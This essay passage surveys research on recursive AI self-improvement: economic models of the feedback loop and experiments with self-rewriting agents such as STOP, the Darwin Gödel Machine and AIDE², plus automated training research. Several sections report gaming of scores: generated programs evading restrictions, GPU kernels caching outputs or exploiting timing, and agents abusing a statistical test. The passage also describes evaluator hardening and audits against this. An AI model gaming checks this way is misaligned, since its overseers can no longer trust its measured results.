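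Duplication could matter a lot. The philosopher Toby Ord analysed OpenAI's published results for groups of AI agents on a computer-security benchmark. Sunehag reports Ord's estimate that four agents needed about twice as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as one agent to reach the same score, and that sixteen needed about four times as many. If the agents work side by side at the same speed, sixteen finish four times as fast as one, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5. A security benchmark may be a poor guide to AI research, but a λ that low would allow an explosion only if *d* were below 0.5, even with easy substitution.

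To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to measure how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The firms bought far more compute per employee, which gave a σ of 2.58 and suggested that compute and labour were good substitutes. But the best models had also grown, so an experiment near their size had become more expensive even though each calculation was cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

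The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions, and the data can't show which is right. The dataset has only 27 observations, one for each firm and year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction was different but constant, the estimates would be unaffected, because the method depends on changes over time. If it varied, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a fixed fraction implies that the number of frontier experiments a firm could run never changed, and that number is one of the two inputs being studied.

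A better test would give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, compute is a bottleneck. Managers may guess badly, but their guesses would still add some evidence to the existing 27 data points.

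### An estimate of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. They ask instead when AI would produce "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In their main calculation, this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than one:

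- the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, once diminishing returns have taken their toll
- the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more capable AI
- the percentage gain in AI capability from 1% better algorithmic efficiency

The product is the ratio *b*/*d* from the simple model, and it plays the same role as *k* in the reactor analogy. When the ratio is above one, *p* is positive.

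The first number is based on an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and an assumption that research effort does too, since staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Equal growth rates give a return of 1. This calculation ignores the compute that laboratories use to run AI researchers, for which there were no public spending figures. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means that research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower than 1 unless algorithmic efficiency is also growing faster.

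For the third number, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. A 2.7-fold increase in training compute has come with a gain of about 6.5 points, and they assume that a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same. To keep the loop going, those 6.5 points must raise research effort 2.7-fold, or about 15% for each point. One point is roughly the gap between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so adopting Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research as a whole about 15% more productive.

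Cunningham and colleagues had almost no evidence for the second number, the speedup per point, and had to improvise an estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Engineers at Anthropic later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, this is about 9% per point, a little under 60% of the 15% the loop needs to sustain itself. Reaching 15% would have required a roughly tenfold overall gain. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

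The conclusion depends heavily on a few uncertain figures. The first row below gives their result, and each of the others changes one assumption in their formula:

| Assumption | Needed per ECI point | Estimated per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Values used by Cunningham and colleagues | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
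| AI makes engineers twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Labour is only a third of research input | 15% | 3% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 17% |

Cunningham and colleagues cite published estimates for both the tenfold and 2.5-fold rates. The fourth row matters because the fourfold gain is self-reported by engineers, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI agents can do, used the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merge to estimate a plausible gain of more than twofold. The fifth row accounts for a laboratory's chip supply, which doesn't grow when its engineers work faster.

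The last row is the strongest reason not to be reassured by the main estimate, because an average since early 2025 is a poor guide to the loop's current strength if most of the gain is recent. The loop was probably below the threshold over the period as a whole, but we can't tell from these numbers whether it still is. Two of the economists, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft in a METR note also called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

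The calculation also treats better algorithms as interchangeable with more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge evidence against this from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large training runs. In the extreme case, algorithms designed for huge runs would give no benefit on small ones, and a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would eventually stop improving its models, however good its ideas were. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms for large runs because growing compute gave them a reason to look for them. An AI restricted to fixed compute might look for algorithms that suit small runs instead.

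In practice, compute grows too. Companies earn more money from better models and can spend it on more chips to train still better ones. This economic loop can add to the software loop and push the total above one, even if neither loop would exceed one alone. Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their calculation because it works more slowly.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not improve all of an AI's abilities. AI could keep getting better at tasks with quick, reliable checks, such as optimising code, and use that skill to improve the algorithms that make it better at those tasks. Its ability to run a business or choose a promising field of research could lag far behind. The loop could continue anyway if skill at easily checked tasks were enough to keep finding improvements, but it may not be. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent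 to a robot that helps pick apples, and in their model agents soon use up the improvements they can easily find.

### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the threshold for a self-sustaining loop as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

*R* = realised gain / hardening.

The realised gain is how much a small improvement in AI raises later research productivity, and the hardening is how much harder further progress becomes. When AI quality is measured on a logarithmic scale, these correspond to *b* and *d*, so *R* is again *b*/*d*. The effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next only if *R* is above one.

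Burtsev treats the realised gain as what AI could contribute multiplied by the fraction that survives testing and makes it into the next system. He calls this fraction "operational closure". Suppose the potential gain is 1.5 and the hardening is 1. If half of the gain survives, *R* is 0.75 and improvements fade, but if 80% survives, *R* is 1.2 and they grow. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold by getting better at testing and adopting its AI's ideas, without a smarter model and with people involved throughout.

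His model also includes the delay before an improvement helps with the next one. The effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of *R* per cycle, however fast the rest of the research goes. With an *R* of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, that is at most 2.25-fold a year, so crossing the threshold may look unremarkable at first. Money, staff and chips can also produce rapid progress when *R* is well below one, so rapid progress is not evidence that a laboratory has crossed the threshold.

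A loop can be important even if *R* never reaches the threshold of one. In one such simulation by Burtsev, the feedback shortens the time from human-level AI to superintelligence from 72 years to 53. In his most extreme simulation, that transition takes less than half a year, after which progress slows because the remaining ideas become too hard. These are illustrations, not forecasts, since Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback and the shape of the limit himself.

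Several laboratories can cross the threshold together even if none does so alone. In a hypothetical pair of identical laboratories, each improvement leads to an average of 0.7 further improvements at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. *R* is then 0.7 within each laboratory but 1.1 across the pair, so anyone who measured only one company could miss that the two had crossed the threshold together.

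The model's main weakness is that nobody has estimated its central quantities. In the basic version, Burtsev also assumes that more compute speeds up research without changing *R*, though he accepts that compute could strengthen the feedback or shorten the cycle. If experiments are the bottleneck, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, buying chips could raise *R* above one.

### Recursive gain

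Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says a system shows "positive recursive gain" if it helps build a successor that needs less work to achieve a comparable further improvement, or achieves a bigger one with the same resources. He counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if this gain continues from one generation to the next.

To make steps comparable, Sunehag judges each one relative to the system that made it. A new model may reach some fixed score more easily than the old one did, but this doesn't show that it can improve on itself more easily. He also requires evidence that the older system contributed to its successor, meaning that changing some part of the older system would have changed how the successor came about.

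His measure separates human work from machine work, which can move in opposite directions. Suppose one improvement takes 400 hours of researchers' time and 20,000 GPU-hours, and with a better model the next takes 100 hours and 60,000 GPU-hours. Each week the researchers can supply 40 hours and the chips 10,000 GPU-hours. If people and machines can work in parallel, the first improvement takes ten weeks, limited by the researchers, and the second takes six, limited by the chips. Saving more human time after that would not speed up the team. Human work per improvement has fallen by three quarters while machine work has tripled, so whether this counts as recursive gain depends on which kind of work one counts.

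Sunehag offers proofs and toy examples but no measurements of real AI systems. In one example, a program searches an unsorted catalogue for words and keeps the partial index it builds, so each round takes less work than the one before. Applying the definition to a real laboratory would be much harder. It refers to the *least* work with which a system could succeed, which nobody can observe, and it needs a scale for judging when a better optimiser and a better set of training data are improvements of the same size. A practical approximation would be to give the old model and the new one the same budget and ask each to improve on the system that produced it. Unlike faster releases or more code, that could at least show whether the next step had become easier.

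## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

An agent can edit its own harness without anyone training a new model, so experiments on harnesses are a cheap way to test whether one improvement helps to find the next. These experiments are based on a 2003 design that relied on mathematical proof. Later systems used testing instead.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can make statements about itself.

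The program has two parts. A problem solver works on the task, while a proof searcher looks for improvements to the whole program, including the searcher itself. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, the environment and a utility function *u*, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. It generates candidate rewrites and proofs until it has proved, for one of the rewrites, that

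*u*(rewrite now) > *u*(keep searching).

The right-hand side includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that waiting for one would be worse. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, though only relative to the axioms, the available resources and the original search method. Because utility covers the rest of the machine's life, the proof must also account for the effect on all later rewrites. It would therefore establish in advance whether a change helps with later changes too, which today's experiments struggle to measure even after the change is made.

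Some of these proofs might be easy. Doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines takes a moment and saves time over a long life, and the machine needs to prove only which utility is larger, without calculating either. Most useful changes are harder to prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a Gödel machine would have to ignore some real improvements even with unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber answers that people can't do much without a proof either, but people often adopt unproven changes after trying them out.

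The time needed to find a proof is a more practical obstacle. Schmidhuber's initial searcher runs many small proof-writing programs and gives the shorter ones more time. He shows that the search takes at most a constant multiple of the time the fastest program would need. But if each instruction is one of ten possibilities and the fastest program is thirty instructions long, that constant is about 10^30.

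An agent based on a language model also lacks the necessary axioms, because nobody knows how to write ones that could prove how billions of weights will respond to a new tool. Even a tool for running tests is not certain to help a coding agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

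The alternative is to try a change and keep it if a score goes up. This gives a much weaker guarantee, because the score may rise by chance, and a higher score is little evidence about later changes. The score also has to come from outside the model. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and sometimes make it worse.

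*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind that ran on GPT-4 and is now mostly of historical interest. It starts with a short program called an improver. Given another program and a way to score it, the improver prompts the language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is a program, it can also try to improve its own code. Its score is then the average result it achieves when improving solutions to a set of ordinary tasks.

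The main task was a puzzle about rows of ten bits. Each row had a label that depended on whether certain hidden positions contained an odd or even number of ones, and some of the labels were wrong. A solution had to predict the labels of new rows. Over five runs with GPT-4, the improver's average score on fresh puzzles rose from about 61% as it rewrote itself. GPT-4 came up with several well-known search methods, such as keeping a list of the best attempts and extending each one.

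The average score fell with the weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. GPT-3.5 often proposed sensible changes but implemented them badly, and the damaged improver then carried out the next round. Only 12% of GPT-3.5's 25 runs gained at least 3%. This kind of loop compounds mistakes as readily as gains, so the same design can raise or lower scores depending on the model it uses.

One of the GPT-4 improvers also did better than the original on five tasks it had not trained on. It scored 75% on a standard logic problem, compared with 21% for the original, but gained less than two percentage points on an assignment problem. Zelikman and colleagues warn that an improver that is better at improving solutions to puzzles need not be better at improving itself. They also don't call the system full RSI, because the language model never changed. A small fraction of the generated programs tried to get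 around their restrictions or exploit flaws in the scoring.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Self-Taught Optimizer keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite can spoil everything that follows. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from May 2025, keeps an archive of agents instead. All of them use language models with frozen weights, and the first agent has just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round works as follows:

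1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working children. If an agent solves a fraction *α* of its tasks and has *n* working children, its weight in the draw is

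1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*).

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 20% but has no children gets 0.047, so the system picks it about half as often. As in POET, a mediocre candidate may later lead to a better one. The ancestors of the best agent on one benchmark included two agents that scored worse than their parents.

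Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix reported problems in real Python projects, the score rose from 20% to 50% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the best agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used during the search, up from 14%. The score rose less on the full benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Almost a third of the apparent gain came from choosing the agent that happened to do well on those 50 tasks.

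The remaining gain was real, and some of it carried over to other benchmarks and models. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to develop it. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rewritten harness solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the original. The harness from the Polyglot run transferred less well, adding slightly more than one percentage point when the researchers switched to either Claude model. The improvements were practical. For example, agents learned to replace single passages instead of whole files, and to make several attempts and have another model choose the best.

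The controls bear more directly on recursion:

| Which agent makes the changes | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent in the archive, to its own code | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the first agent, to any agent in the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always the best agent so far, to its own code | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always the latest working agent, to its own code | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the second row, the agent doing the improving stayed fixed while the agents it worked on could get better. Progress soon tapered off, and the final scores were 10 or 11 points lower than in the full system. On SWE-bench, 51% of the full system's new agents could still edit code, against 33% with the fixed improver. Over 80 rounds, that is about 41 usable agents instead of 26. The improved agents apparently broke their own code less often, which left the search more agents to choose from. This is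 modest evidence that better agents were also better at improving agents.

But one run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the controls with a fixed improver or no archive cost about $10,000 each. The full system and the fixed improver both ran for 80 rounds, and we don't know what the fixed improver would have achieved with another $12,000. The full system's three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a 10-point gap on that benchmark is probably not just luck.

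The starting agent was also easy to improve. An agent that has to overwrite a whole file to change one line is bad at programming, and therefore at improving its own code. A better editing tool fixes both problems. Zhang and colleagues assume that this link between coding and self-improvement holds in general. It may weaken once an agent has all the obvious tools and needs better ideas, which in this system came from o1 rather than the agent.

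### Later systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses which agents to modify partly by their own scores, but an agent's score is only a rough guide to how well its descendants will do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes how the Huxley-Gödel Machine instead estimates an agent's potential from the results of all its descendants. This is closer to what a Gödel machine would try to prove, because a Gödel machine evaluates a change partly by the later changes it leads to. The survey also describes Live-SWE-agent (2025), which builds and changes its own tools while working on a software problem, without a separate search beforehand.

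People also wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for keeping an archive and choosing parents, and its agents could not change them. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too, as the earlier Gödel Agent did, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). This lets the system search for better ways to improve agents, but it also gives the system more ways to damage itself, and making the procedure editable doesn't necessarily make it better.

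### AIDE²: two loops and a private grade

The most thorough experiment of this kind so far is AIDE², from Weco AI. It improves agents that do a kind of AI research, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine improves coding agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE² as two nested loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a score to raise. It might have to train a more accurate model, find a faster route through a network or improve another agent's prompts. It tries one version after another until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers both the language model and running the code, and then submits one solution. Fixing the budget prevents an agent from winning simply by spending more.

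In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. Each new version works through every task, and its grade is the average score of its solutions on private data it never saw. If the grade beats the best so far, the outer loop edits the new version next.

The outer agent, a product that Weco's engineers had developed over two years, ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The research agents ran on a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, because testing each version cost far more than proposing it. The first research agent was a simplified version of an older Weco system. It always built on its highest-scoring attempt and added the full history of its work to its prompts.

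The main run lasted eight days. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two repeat runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

Srikanth and colleagues treat the seven acceptances as evidence of a sustained trend, but the number alone is weak evidence. If all 100 agents had been equally good and their grades had differed only by luck, the best grade so far would still have risen about four times on average, because the *n*th grade would have a 1/*n* chance of being the highest yet, and ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/100 is about 4.2. The size of the rise, 0.075, is better evidence, since Srikanth and colleagues regard differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise.

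The private data changed which rewrites were accepted. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the scores the agents could see, so a system that relied on those scores would have accepted them. But the outer agent saw the private grades of earlier versions, and with 99 attempts it had many chances to fit even a private test by accident. The researchers therefore ran the agents on four outside benchmarks that had played no part in the selection.

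### What held up on other tasks

In the table, the columns for steps 47 and 85 show the agents after five and seven accepted rewrites. The figures after ± are standard errors, and higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | First agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
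| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The rewritten agents beat the first agent on all four benchmarks, so the gains did not come only from fitting the tasks used for selection. The weather task was unlike anything in the selection set. In all three attempts at it, both rewritten agents found similar changes to the numerical methods of a physics-based forecasting model, while the first agent and the human-built one each made comparable changes at most once. However, this is only one task with three attempts per agent.

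The comparison with the human-built agent is less clear. The step-85 agent was level with it on FML-Bench and slightly ahead on MLE-Bench, by a margin about as large as chance could produce. Relative to the noise, its lead was largest on ALE-Bench, where the human-built agent, after two years of engineering, was no better than the simplified agent that started the run. The last two rewrites improved results only on ALE-Bench. On the other three benchmarks, the step-85 agent did about as well as the step-47 agent.

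Most of the changes dealt with familiar problems in agent design. The step-85 agent divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and gives more attempts to the strategies that have worked best. Every five steps it also tries a different strategy on its best solution, in case the current strategy has stopped producing gains. It replaces the full history in its prompts with a short summary, which makes the prompts 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run, depending on the benchmark. Shorter prompts cost less, so the agent can make more attempts on a fixed budget.

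Some of the code probably does nothing. One new rule was supposed to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the held-out runs, they found that the rule had never changed the choice. Another change fixed a scoring script that marked every test case as failed if any one of them failed. The fix was useful, but part of the rise in the grade may have come from better scoring rather than better research.

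### Less reward hacking

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on GPU programs, a type of task that was not in the selection set. Each agent tried to make small programs run faster in isolation, and the researchers then used those programs in training real models. They counted a program as reward hacking if it gained more than 2% in the isolated test but either crashed in training or kept less than half of its speed-up there.

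The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85. The human-built agent's rate was 39%. The outer loop did not select for a lower rate directly, but it selected on private scores, which favours solutions that work on unseen data. The step-85 agent's prompts also include a reminder that the score will be based on hidden data.

The percentages correspond to about 21, 15 and 12 of the 38 cases, so the lead over the human-built agent is only three cases. The measure also counts any program that is fast in isolation but slow in training, even if it didn't exploit a flaw in the test. An agent that sped up fewer programs would also have fewer chances to be counted. The fall from 21 cases to 12 is encouraging, but it doesn't show that self-improvement generally makes agents more honest.

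### Whether the improved agent improves agents better

None of the systems in these experiments changed its model's weights. The agents stored what they learned in code and prompts, and the model limited what they could do with it. AIDE² shows that a good harness can sometimes make up for a weaker model. On ALE-Bench, the step-85 harness with Gemini 3 Flash beat the first harness with the much stronger Claude Fable 5 on the same budget. But on MLE-Bench, Fable 5 did about equally well with either harness. If stronger models benefit less from a better harness, this kind of self-improvement will matter less as models get better, unless the loop can also train them.

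The main AIDE² run was also less recursive than the paper's title suggests. The research agent improved, but the human-built agent did all the rewriting. Better research agents could build on earlier changes, but they could not improve the search itself.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they call an ignition test. They let the step-47 agent do the rewriting in three new runs and the human-built agent in three others. All six runs began with the step-47 agent's code and lasted 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 when the step-47 agent did the rewriting and 0.782 when the human-built one did. The step-47 agent reached its final level after roughly 20 steps instead of 40, but the researchers consider three runs each too few to show that it was faster. They call the test inconclusive and say the step-47 agent was at least not obviously worse at rewriting.

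This doesn't contradict the Darwin Gödel Machine's result, because the improver used for comparison there was a deliberately crude starting agent, not a polished product. The step-47 agent may well be a better improver than the simplified agent it descends from, but the ignition test didn't compare them. The test may also have left too little room for improvement. The main run had already reached 0.778, and if Gemini 3 Flash can't do much better on these tasks with any harness, even a much better improver would finish with about the same grade.

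A more conclusive experiment would have the first agent, the rewritten agent and the human-built agent each run the outer loop. Each would work on the same set of unfamiliar research agents that still had obvious weaknesses, using the same model and the same total budget, with testing counted. The researchers would then compare the resulting research agents on tasks that neither loop had used.

They would also need many more runs. Suppose the grades of identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the better improver adds 0.005 on average. They would need about 63 runs for each improver to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Srikanth and colleagues say that even a few more runs with full testing would be too expensive.

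A win for the rewritten agent would show that the loop had produced a better improver once. To show that the process continues, the researchers would have to let the winner build a successor and test whether that successor is an even better improver. An advantage that held steady or grew over several generations on the same budget would be the first direct evidence of a harness loop that sustains itself.

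## Automated research against a fixed score

The harness experiments did not change the underlying models. Agents can also look for better ways to train a model or for faster programs to run it. Most published experiments of this kind use fixed-score tasks, in which a person sets the goal and the measure in advance, and the agent comes up with ideas, writes the code and chooses what to try next.

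### Why training and GPU programs suit automation

In a search with hundreds of attempts, each attempt has to be quick to run and easy to judge. Training a small language model suits this well because it takes minutes and is judged by a single number, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on. GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation such as multiplying two matrices, suit it even better. An evaluator can run a new kernel, compare its output with that of a slow but reliable program, and time it within seconds.

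Recursive used tasks like these for its first public results, published on 11 June 2026, four weeks after its launch. In its post, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, the company explains that the tasks have clear measures, that results vary relatively little from run to run, and that developers can harden the evaluators against cheating. If results varied more, a system would have to repeat every experiment many times to tell a real gain from luck.

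Research on large models has few of these advantages. A full training run can take months and costs too much to repeat, and no single number measures how useful the finished model is. Success on the small tasks shows that a system can find improvements when it gets quick, reliable feedback, but many of those improvements may not help a large model.

### Autoresearch and the NanoGPT speedrun

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote a small program called autoresearch that has become a popular starting point for such systems. An agent receives code that trains a small language model on one GPU for five minutes. The agent changes the code, trains the model, keeps the change if the loss fell, and then tries something else. It can run about 100 experiments in a night.

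The fixed five-minute limit allows very different changes to be compared. A larger network learns more from each batch of text but gets through fewer batches in that time, so it scores better only if the extra learning per batch outweighs the loss of batches. The score is the average number of bits needed to store each byte of new text using the model's predictions. At 0.9372 bits per byte, a million bytes of text shrink to about 117,000 bytes.

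The NanoGPT speedrun is older and began as a competition between people. Contestants train a copy of GPT-2 and try to reach a loss of 3.28 in the least time. This loss is per token, so it isn't comparable with autoresearch's bits per byte. By May 2025, 21 records had brought the time down from 45 minutes to about 3, and by June 2026 the best time was 79.7 seconds. Bakouch (2026) writes in *the era of (auto) research* that contestants can change almost anything, including the network's architecture, as long as they keep the same training and validation data. He also describes a newer version, the optimizer speedrun, in which they can change only the optimizer and its settings. It counts training steps instead of seconds, so a method that takes longer per step can still win if it needs fewer steps.

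### Recursive's results of June 2026

Recursive reported records on autoresearch, on the original speedrun and on SOL-ExecBench, a set of 235 GPU kernels from Nvidia.

| Task | Previous best | Recursive | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte | 2.8% lower loss |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds | 2.8% less time |
| SOL-ExecBench | 0.699 | 0.754 | 18% of the remaining gap |

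The 2.8% figure understates the autoresearch gain. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model could bring the loss near zero, and small reductions can take a lot of extra training. Recursive's solution reached the loss of Karpathy's overnight run about 1.3 times as fast as the previous best solution. The previous best came from autoresearch@home, where several dozen people and hundreds of their agents had worked on the same task.

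Recursive took some care over the comparison. It removed minor reward hacks from the community's solution before measuring it, and averaged the result over ten random seeds, the numbers that set a run's random choices. Its system had searched on Nvidia H100 chips, so the company tested the solution on the newer B200 to match the hardware used for the public results. It also released material from the runs for others to inspect. But the scores don't show how much compute each side used, and a system that runs ten times as many experiments should find more improvements even if its ideas are no better.

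Recursive's speedrun record was a small gain, cutting the time by 2.2 seconds. The records up to May 2025 had each cut it by about an eighth on average. Many people had already worked hard on this code, so few large savings probably remained.

On SOL-ExecBench, a score of 1.0 represents the estimated best performance the hardware could achieve. Recursive narrowed the gap to that estimate by about 18%, from 0.301 to 0.246. The score doesn't measure speed directly, so this doesn't mean the kernels ran 18% faster. The result does show that the system found improvements across a large set of programs, which is harder to achieve by luck than a single record.

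### The start from a weak baseline

Karpathy's starting code contains many good design choices, so a system that starts from it benefits from a lot of human work. Recursive also tried a much weaker start, a plain Transformer (the standard network design for language models) with AdamW, a common optimiser. From there, its system lowered the loss from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's best. That is about 84% of the way from the weak start to the company's record of 0.9109, so the good starting code still helped, but the system could make up for most of its absence.

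The system did not necessarily invent the replacements. Language models learn from public code and papers, and the company acknowledges in its June post that the underlying models may know many public techniques, including ones the autoresearch@home community used or created. The company says the weak-start run shows that its system can assemble a competitive training method, and does not claim that the system independently rediscovered the parts. That reading is sensible, and combining known techniques into a competitive method is still a useful skill.

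On social media, Recursive made the bolder claim that its system, not its team, invented the code and ideas behind the results, according to Clauday's *Loop Daily* (2026), a digest of such posts. Both statements can be true if "invented" includes choosing and adapting known methods. The best autoresearch solutions combined changes to the architecture, the optimiser and the compiler settings, among other things. One of the biggest gains came from a richer memory for the most recent text, which extended a feature of the starting code. To show that a system found an idea without having read about it, researchers could use a model whose training data ended before the idea was published.

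### Screening for reward hacking

Agents tried to cheat on all three benchmarks, especially SOL-ExecBench, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*. Some kernels stored their outputs or kept other information from one call to the next. Others exploited the timing, for instance by doing some of the work outside the measured period.

Recursive's system checks for false gains during the search as well as at the end, and its automatic checks get stricter as the search proceeds. Early checks save money and protect the final score. If a false gain survives, the system may spend days building on it, and those experiments will teach it only how to fool the test.

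Recursive also strengthens the evaluator over time, using feedback from people and AI, as the search gets better at finding loopholes. The goal stays fixed, but people still have to work out whether the score measures it, and this is part of the research even when agents write all the kernels. After each correction, a solution that passed the old checks may fail the new ones.

### Reproducing known improvements

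A year earlier, agents struggled to reproduce even improvements that people had already found. Zhao, Magka and colleagues, a group largely from Meta, tested this with *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), which turns the history of the NanoGPT speedrun into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent receives the code for one record and has to reproduce the improvement that led to the next, with or without hints. The best agents recovered less than half of the speed-up. If people had cut the time from 10 minutes to 8, for example, an agent would have recovered half by getting it down to 9.

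That result is now mainly of historical interest because the models are more than a year old. It measured implementation rather than originality, since the agent could receive a hint describing what to build. But it is a useful reminder that a good idea can fail to improve the score, and so look wrong, because the agent implemented it badly.

### Prime Intellect's 153 runs

In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which describes 153 runs with 18 models on the optimizer speedrun. The agents had no hints and no internet access. Each run had eight dedicated H200 GPUs, and the longest lasted more than eight days.

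The agents started with code that needed 3,290 training steps to reach the target loss. The latest record claimed by humans was 2,600 steps. To claim a record, an agent had to train its version eight times with random seeds it could not change. The average loss had to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28, which left about one chance in a thousand of passing by luck. Prime Intellect added these rules because agents in earlier runs had abused the statistical test. A separate model audited the new runs every hour and found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

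The table shows each model's best run for six of the 18 models. The last column is the share of the gap between 3,290 and 2,600 steps that the agent closed.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Days | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
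| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

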